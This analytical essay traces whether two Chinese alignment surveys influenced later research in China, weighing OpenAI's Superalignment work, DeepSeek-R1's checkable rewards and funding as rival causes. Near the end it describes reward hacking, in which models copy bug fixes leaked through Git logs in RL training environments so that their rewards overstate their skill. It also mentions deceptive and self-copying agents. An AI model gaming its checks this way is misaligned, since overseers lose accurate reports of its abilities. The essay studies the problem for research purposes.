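Rodemann and colleagues define backward alignment differently from the survey. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot after its release and finds that it gives dangerous medical advice. In the survey's terms, the test is backward alignment, and retraining the chatbot to fix the problem is forward alignment again. By Rodemann and colleagues' definition, the test alone isn't alignment, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the retraining is backward alignment. They still list safety evaluations, governance and interpretability as examples of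 backward alignment, although none of these changes a parameter by itself. They acknowledge that the line between forward and backward is often blurred in practice, for example when a model keeps learning as its environment changes.

The change does little harm to the paper's argument, which is mainly about observed behavior. But it shows why shared vocabulary can mislead, since anyone searching for "forward alignment" and "backward alignment" would count this paper as adopting the survey's framework, even though it changed half of their meaning. The paper also isn't evidence about Chinese research, because the team works at universities in Germany and Austria.

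Rodemann and colleagues say their paper was partly inspired by a different one, which argued in 2024 that AI agents should adapt to their environment and their own constraints as well as to human intentions. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI attributes what seems to be the same argument to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. So Chinese alignment research probably helped set their research agenda in Munich, but the survey supplied only some of the terminology.

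### How the survey reached students

The Peking University team built a website with tutorials and other resources to accompany its survey. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #4* mentioned the site in late 2023, when it reported the survey's release on October 30. Three Concordia staff had co-written the survey, as the newsletter disclosed, so the notice wasn't independent. The newsletter explains Chinese developments in English, so more foreigners than Chinese students probably learned about the survey from it.

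The survey's co-authors may have mattered more in China than its content. They include Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory; Guo Yike, provost of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology; and Zhu Song-Chun, dean of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. A student could point to these names when a supervisor asked whether alignment was a serious subject. This influence would make alignment in general more acceptable, but it would not favor amplification over, say, tests for harmful answers.

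Ji and colleagues presented the Chinese-language overview in Taiyuan in July 2024, and it appeared in the conference's "Frontier Forum" volume. Computational linguists are a good audience for anyone who wants to change how people train language models. But most of those at the conference would have known about RLHF for more than a year by then, and the CAS survey had come out a month before. Someone who took up automated feedback after the conference could have got the idea from either team or from another source.

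The website and the overview show that the authors tried to teach the subject, but not how many people learned it or what those people did next. A course reading list that included the survey, followed by student projects on the methods it describes, would be much stronger evidence of influence.

There is some evidence of demand for courses. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, say that they created one of the largest AI safety communities in China and that employees of AI laboratories often take its courses. For their next project, they want to find faults in the environments that Chinese companies use for reinforcement learning, a problem that has grown with the use of automatically checked rewards. The project isn't about amplification, recursive reward modeling (RRM) or debate.

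### How many papers, and when

Concordia has counted Chinese papers on the safety of frontier AI, by which it mainly means large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. *The State of AI Safety in China*, published in May 2024, found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month over the seven months before that.

The later period begins almost exactly when *AI Alignment* came out, but that doesn't show that the survey caused the increase in papers. The periods divide there because Concordia's first report had come out in October 2023 and the new one covered what had happened since. The two averages would differ in the same way if the number of papers had risen steadily throughout the year. Many of the papers from November and December must also have been under way before anyone could read the survey.

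Any of several other events around the same time could have persuaded a researcher that safety was a good subject to work on. Concordia AI reported that a group of Chinese and Western scientists called for AI developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governance. On October 8, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association founded under the direction of four government departments, announced a project called "Deep Alignment". It planned to publish a guide to aligning AI with human values and to promote tools for measuring alignment. Ten days later, President Xi Jinping announced an initiative on global AI governance that called for AI to remain under human control. The government's involvement probably influenced researchers more than a preprint did.

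Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced a new edition of the report on July 14, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the new edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored about one paper in ten. The 2024 edition had identified 11 key groups, each with a researcher who had guided at least three papers over the past year. If Concordia's criteria stayed the same, the number of key groups more than doubled in two years.

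Interest also grew outside China. Rodemann and colleagues found more than 1,500 papers with alignment-related keywords from 2024. Chinese researchers would probably have written more about safety even without the surveys, so the subjects they chose are better evidence of the surveys' influence than the number of papers they wrote.

### Which subjects

Concordia sorted the papers in its 2024 report into alignment, robustness, monitoring and systemic safety (which covers wider risks, such as cyberattacks), categories based on the work of the American researcher Dan Hendrycks. It didn't use the objectives or the forward and backward divisions from *AI Alignment*, although three of its staff had helped to write that survey. Perhaps Hendrycks's categories were easier to apply to individual papers or more familiar to foreign readers. Still, if even Concordia didn't organize Chinese safety research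 by the survey's framework, few others are likely to have done so.

Alignment was the most popular category. *The State of AI Safety in China* reported that this work had moved beyond improving RLHF and included "some preliminary attempts towards scalable oversight". Its supporting example is Yang Yaodong's work on weak-to-strong correction, the method behind Aligner. Yang was the survey's corresponding author, so Concordia's clearest example of scalable oversight came from the survey's own group, about six months after the survey.

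The other alignment papers that Concordia picked out have little to do with supervising systems that people can't judge. ByteDance and Fudan University worked on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or behavior from a trained model. Tianjin University tested whether control over a model's values carries over from one language to another. In another Fudan paper, agents adapted to changing social norms. A team from Microsoft Research Asia and the International Digital Economy Academy tried to improve on constitutional AI, which *AI Alignment* discusses under scalable oversight. But the team's method combined a library of safety guidelines with the model's inputs, which helps a model follow rules more than it helps a person check difficult work.

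The technical slides don't mention amplification, RRM or debate. They describe only notable papers from Concordia's database, so a few papers on these methods may exist. Later newsletters also give the impression that such papers are rare. The issue that Concordia AI published about early 2025 had "papers on superalignment" in its subtitle. After that, *AI Safety in China* #21 featured papers on deception, #23 featured protein models and agents that copy themselves, and #24 featured tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks.

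The emphasis on agents continued into 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* highlighted deceptive agents, weaknesses in how agents use tools, and automated ways to look for failures. Another issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, listed agent security, interpretability and AI for science. The editors who chose these highlights write mainly about policy and may find a test of cyberattack skills easier to explain than a recursive training scheme. But if amplification or RRM had become a popular subject in China, it would probably have appeared among the highlights.

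Chinese groups wrote several papers on weak-to-strong generalization, a few on debate and critiques, and hardly any on amplification or RRM. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a large influence from the survey. *AI Alignment* introduced amplification, RRM, debate and weak-to-strong generalization in the same part of the paper, and its revised version described them all as promising, so a reader with no other source of ideas might have picked any of them. Something else must explain the difference. The cost of the experiments and the attention each method was getting elsewhere are obvious candidates.

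### Earlier Chinese work

Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen summarized approaches to alignment in 2021, two years before the Peking University survey, which Gao co-authored. If senior Chinese researchers were already interested in the subject, the survey may have resulted from that interest rather than started it.

If this explanation is right, some of the same people should have been working on alignment before October 2023, which the survey's influence can't account for. Gao's involvement in both projects fits. Huawei and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had published a method in which a model learned to recognize and explain the faults in bad answers. Concordia AI reported it in the same newsletter as the survey, so it can't have been a response to the survey. According to the newsletter, the method did better than RLHF and ordinary fine-tuning in tests on a 7-billion-parameter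 model. It is an early Chinese example of a model criticizing answers, a subject the CAS survey team took up in 2025.

However, the 2021 summary doesn't explain the later growth in papers very well. Two years after it appeared, Concordia was still finding only six papers a month. Researchers in 2021 had no ChatGPT to make the subject seem urgent and few capable open models to experiment on. If a summary by such senior people had little visible effect under those conditions, it is also somewhat less likely that the 2023 survey caused the later growth by itself.

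### Other surveys

Chinese researchers had published similar surveys before *AI Alignment*. Researchers at Huawei published one in July 2023 on aligning language models. On September 26, a team at Tianjin University led by Xiong Deyi released *Large Language Model Alignment: A Survey*, 34 days before the Peking University survey. The Tianjin survey divided methods into inner and outer alignment, and it covered scalable oversight, interpretability and adversarial attacks. The Tianjin group released another survey, on evaluating language models, on the same day as *AI Alignment*.

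The competing surveys make it harder to show that *AI Alignment* set the research agenda, even for people who learned about scalable oversight from it. Without it, many of them would presumably have read the Tianjin survey or another one and found much the same list of topics. If so, the Peking University survey was useful to them but didn't change what they studied.

If the other surveys mattered as much as *AI Alignment*, later papers should use a mixture of frameworks and cite whichever survey was convenient. If *AI Alignment* had a special influence, terms of its own such as RICE, RLxF, and forward and backward alignment should be common in those papers. Use of the distinction between inner and outer alignment wouldn't show which survey had influence, because English-language writing already used it by 2020.

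*On the Essence and Prospect* (2024), a survey from Microsoft Research Asia and its university partners, uses its own framework. It treats the AI system $A$ and the person $H$ as agents who each assign a utility to every action, and it calls the system aligned if, for any two actions $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$U_H(y_1) > U_H(y_2) \;\Rightarrow\; U_A(y_1) > U_A(y_2)$$

Under this definition, the system should prefer whichever action would serve the person better, even if the person can't tell which one that is. For a research plan that nobody can evaluate, $U_H$ may still have a value, but a developer has no reliable way to learn it from people's choices.

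*On the Essence and Prospect* lists seven challenges, including the time and labor needed to annotate training data and, separately, scalable oversight, which it defines as the challenge of controlling models that become much more powerful than people. *AI Alignment* puts these two problems under one heading, but *On the Essence and Prospect* uses "scalable oversight" only for the harder one. Its source is the 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues, which the CAS survey also cites for this problem.

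The conference version cites the 2018 paper on reward modeling, the original paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Aligner, but not *AI Alignment* or the original papers on amplification and debate. So the team knew the Peking University group's work on Aligner but still took the oversight problem directly from the English-language literature. Citing the group's method instead of its survey may be another case of authors preferring original papers. But the group's experimental work could also have spread its ideas without the survey.

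### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

OpenAI announced its Superalignment programme in July 2023, almost four months before *AI Alignment* appeared, and published the weak-to-strong experiment that December. If OpenAI was the main cause of the later Chinese research, Chinese papers should concentrate on weak-to-strong generalization, use the word "superalignment", and begin to appear soon after December 2023. Researchers in other countries should also have made similar choices at about the same time. If the survey was the main cause, Chinese papers should cover its approaches more evenly and begin to appear from October 2023.

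The evidence fits influence from OpenAI much better than influence from the survey. The papers from other Chinese groups start from OpenAI's experiment, and the earliest of them appeared about two months after it. The survey itself was revised to include weak-to-strong generalization because of the experiment.

The term "superalignment" also stayed in use after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. The following year, Concordia was still applying it to a group of Chinese papers and Zeng Yi's group was giving it a new definition, so Chinese researchers had evidently adopted it by then. Neither survey's special terms have spread nearly as visibly.

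OpenAI's influence doesn't rule out a smaller role for the surveys. The announcement may have made the subject exciting, while *AI Alignment* may have helped people who couldn't follow the scattered English-language papers and blog posts. That contribution would be difficult to detect from citations, since people would still name OpenAI as the source of the problem. OpenAI's experiment also doesn't explain *Self-Steering Optimization*, which took its categories from the CAS survey, though the survey's own authors wrote that paper.

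### The turn to checkable rewards

The rival explanation is different for the CAS survey. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Rodemann and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained the model's reasoning with rule-based rewards. On a mathematics problem, for example, a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one and give a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The developer then doesn't need annotators to compare solutions or a reward model to predict their choices.

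Such rewards make feedback easier to get, but they don't help with work that nobody knows how to check. Even for code, a program can't determine whether the tests cover everything that matters.

If DeepSeek's success was the main cause, work on automated training signals should have shifted in 2025 toward mathematics and code, and toward collecting problems with checkable answers. Groups that had never read the CAS survey, including groups outside China, should have made the same shift. If the survey was the main cause, the work should have started in mid-2024 and covered all four of the survey's sources of signals. Researchers should have paid particular attention to methods in which a model learns from its own outputs, since Cao and colleagues considered these among the most promising.

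The Qwen3 report fits the DeepSeek explanation because it points to DeepSeek-R1 and not to the survey. The CAS team's work fits it less well. Guan and colleagues proposed a research program on verifiers in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek-R1. They may have been responding to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released that September, but they had also just spent a good deal of time surveying automated signals. DeepSeek therefore explains the popularity of checkable rewards better than it explains this team's interest in them.

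The shift to checkable rewards has also created new problems, which neither survey's list of methods would have led people to study in such detail. A model that learns from a checker will exploit any mistake in it. CMLKevin and Sun report that two-thirds of the training environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through Git logs, which record the history of changes to a program. If the history contains the correct fix for a bug, a model can copy it instead of working it out.

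Suppose honest attempts succeed 30% of the time and copying succeeds 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning will push the model toward copying, and its average reward will approach 0.95. The model will seem to have become about three times as good at fixing bugs to anyone who looks only at the rewards. It is like the office robot that hides dirt under the rug, except that it does thousands of tasks and no user checks its work.

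CMLKevin and Sun want to put staff inside Chinese laboratories to find and repair such environments. They say the laboratories are interested, but that project leaders want their senior researchers to work on capabilities and are reluctant to slow development. They estimate that the main Chinese companies each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and reducing harm. They also ask for investment and donations in their post, so they have a reason to emphasize how neglected the problem is. But in October 2026 Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking by agents, so DeepSeek seems to have been working on the problem too.

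Funding may explain some of these choices even if the surveys and famous experiments had no influence. According to EconoTimes, Nick Corvino, who wrote about Chinese AI safety for the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that independent safety researchers in China have few full-time positions and very little philanthropic funding. He thinks this favors work inside established institutions, while commercial safety providers depend on paying customers. The available donation figures don't show how much money independent groups receive, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. These funding conditions would favor research that helps a laboratory train its next model or that a university group can publish quickly. Repairing a broken environment helps with training, and a weak-to-strong experiment can run on one machine. A full test of amplification or RRM would take several rounds of training with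 people involved in each, and few companies would have an immediate use for the result.
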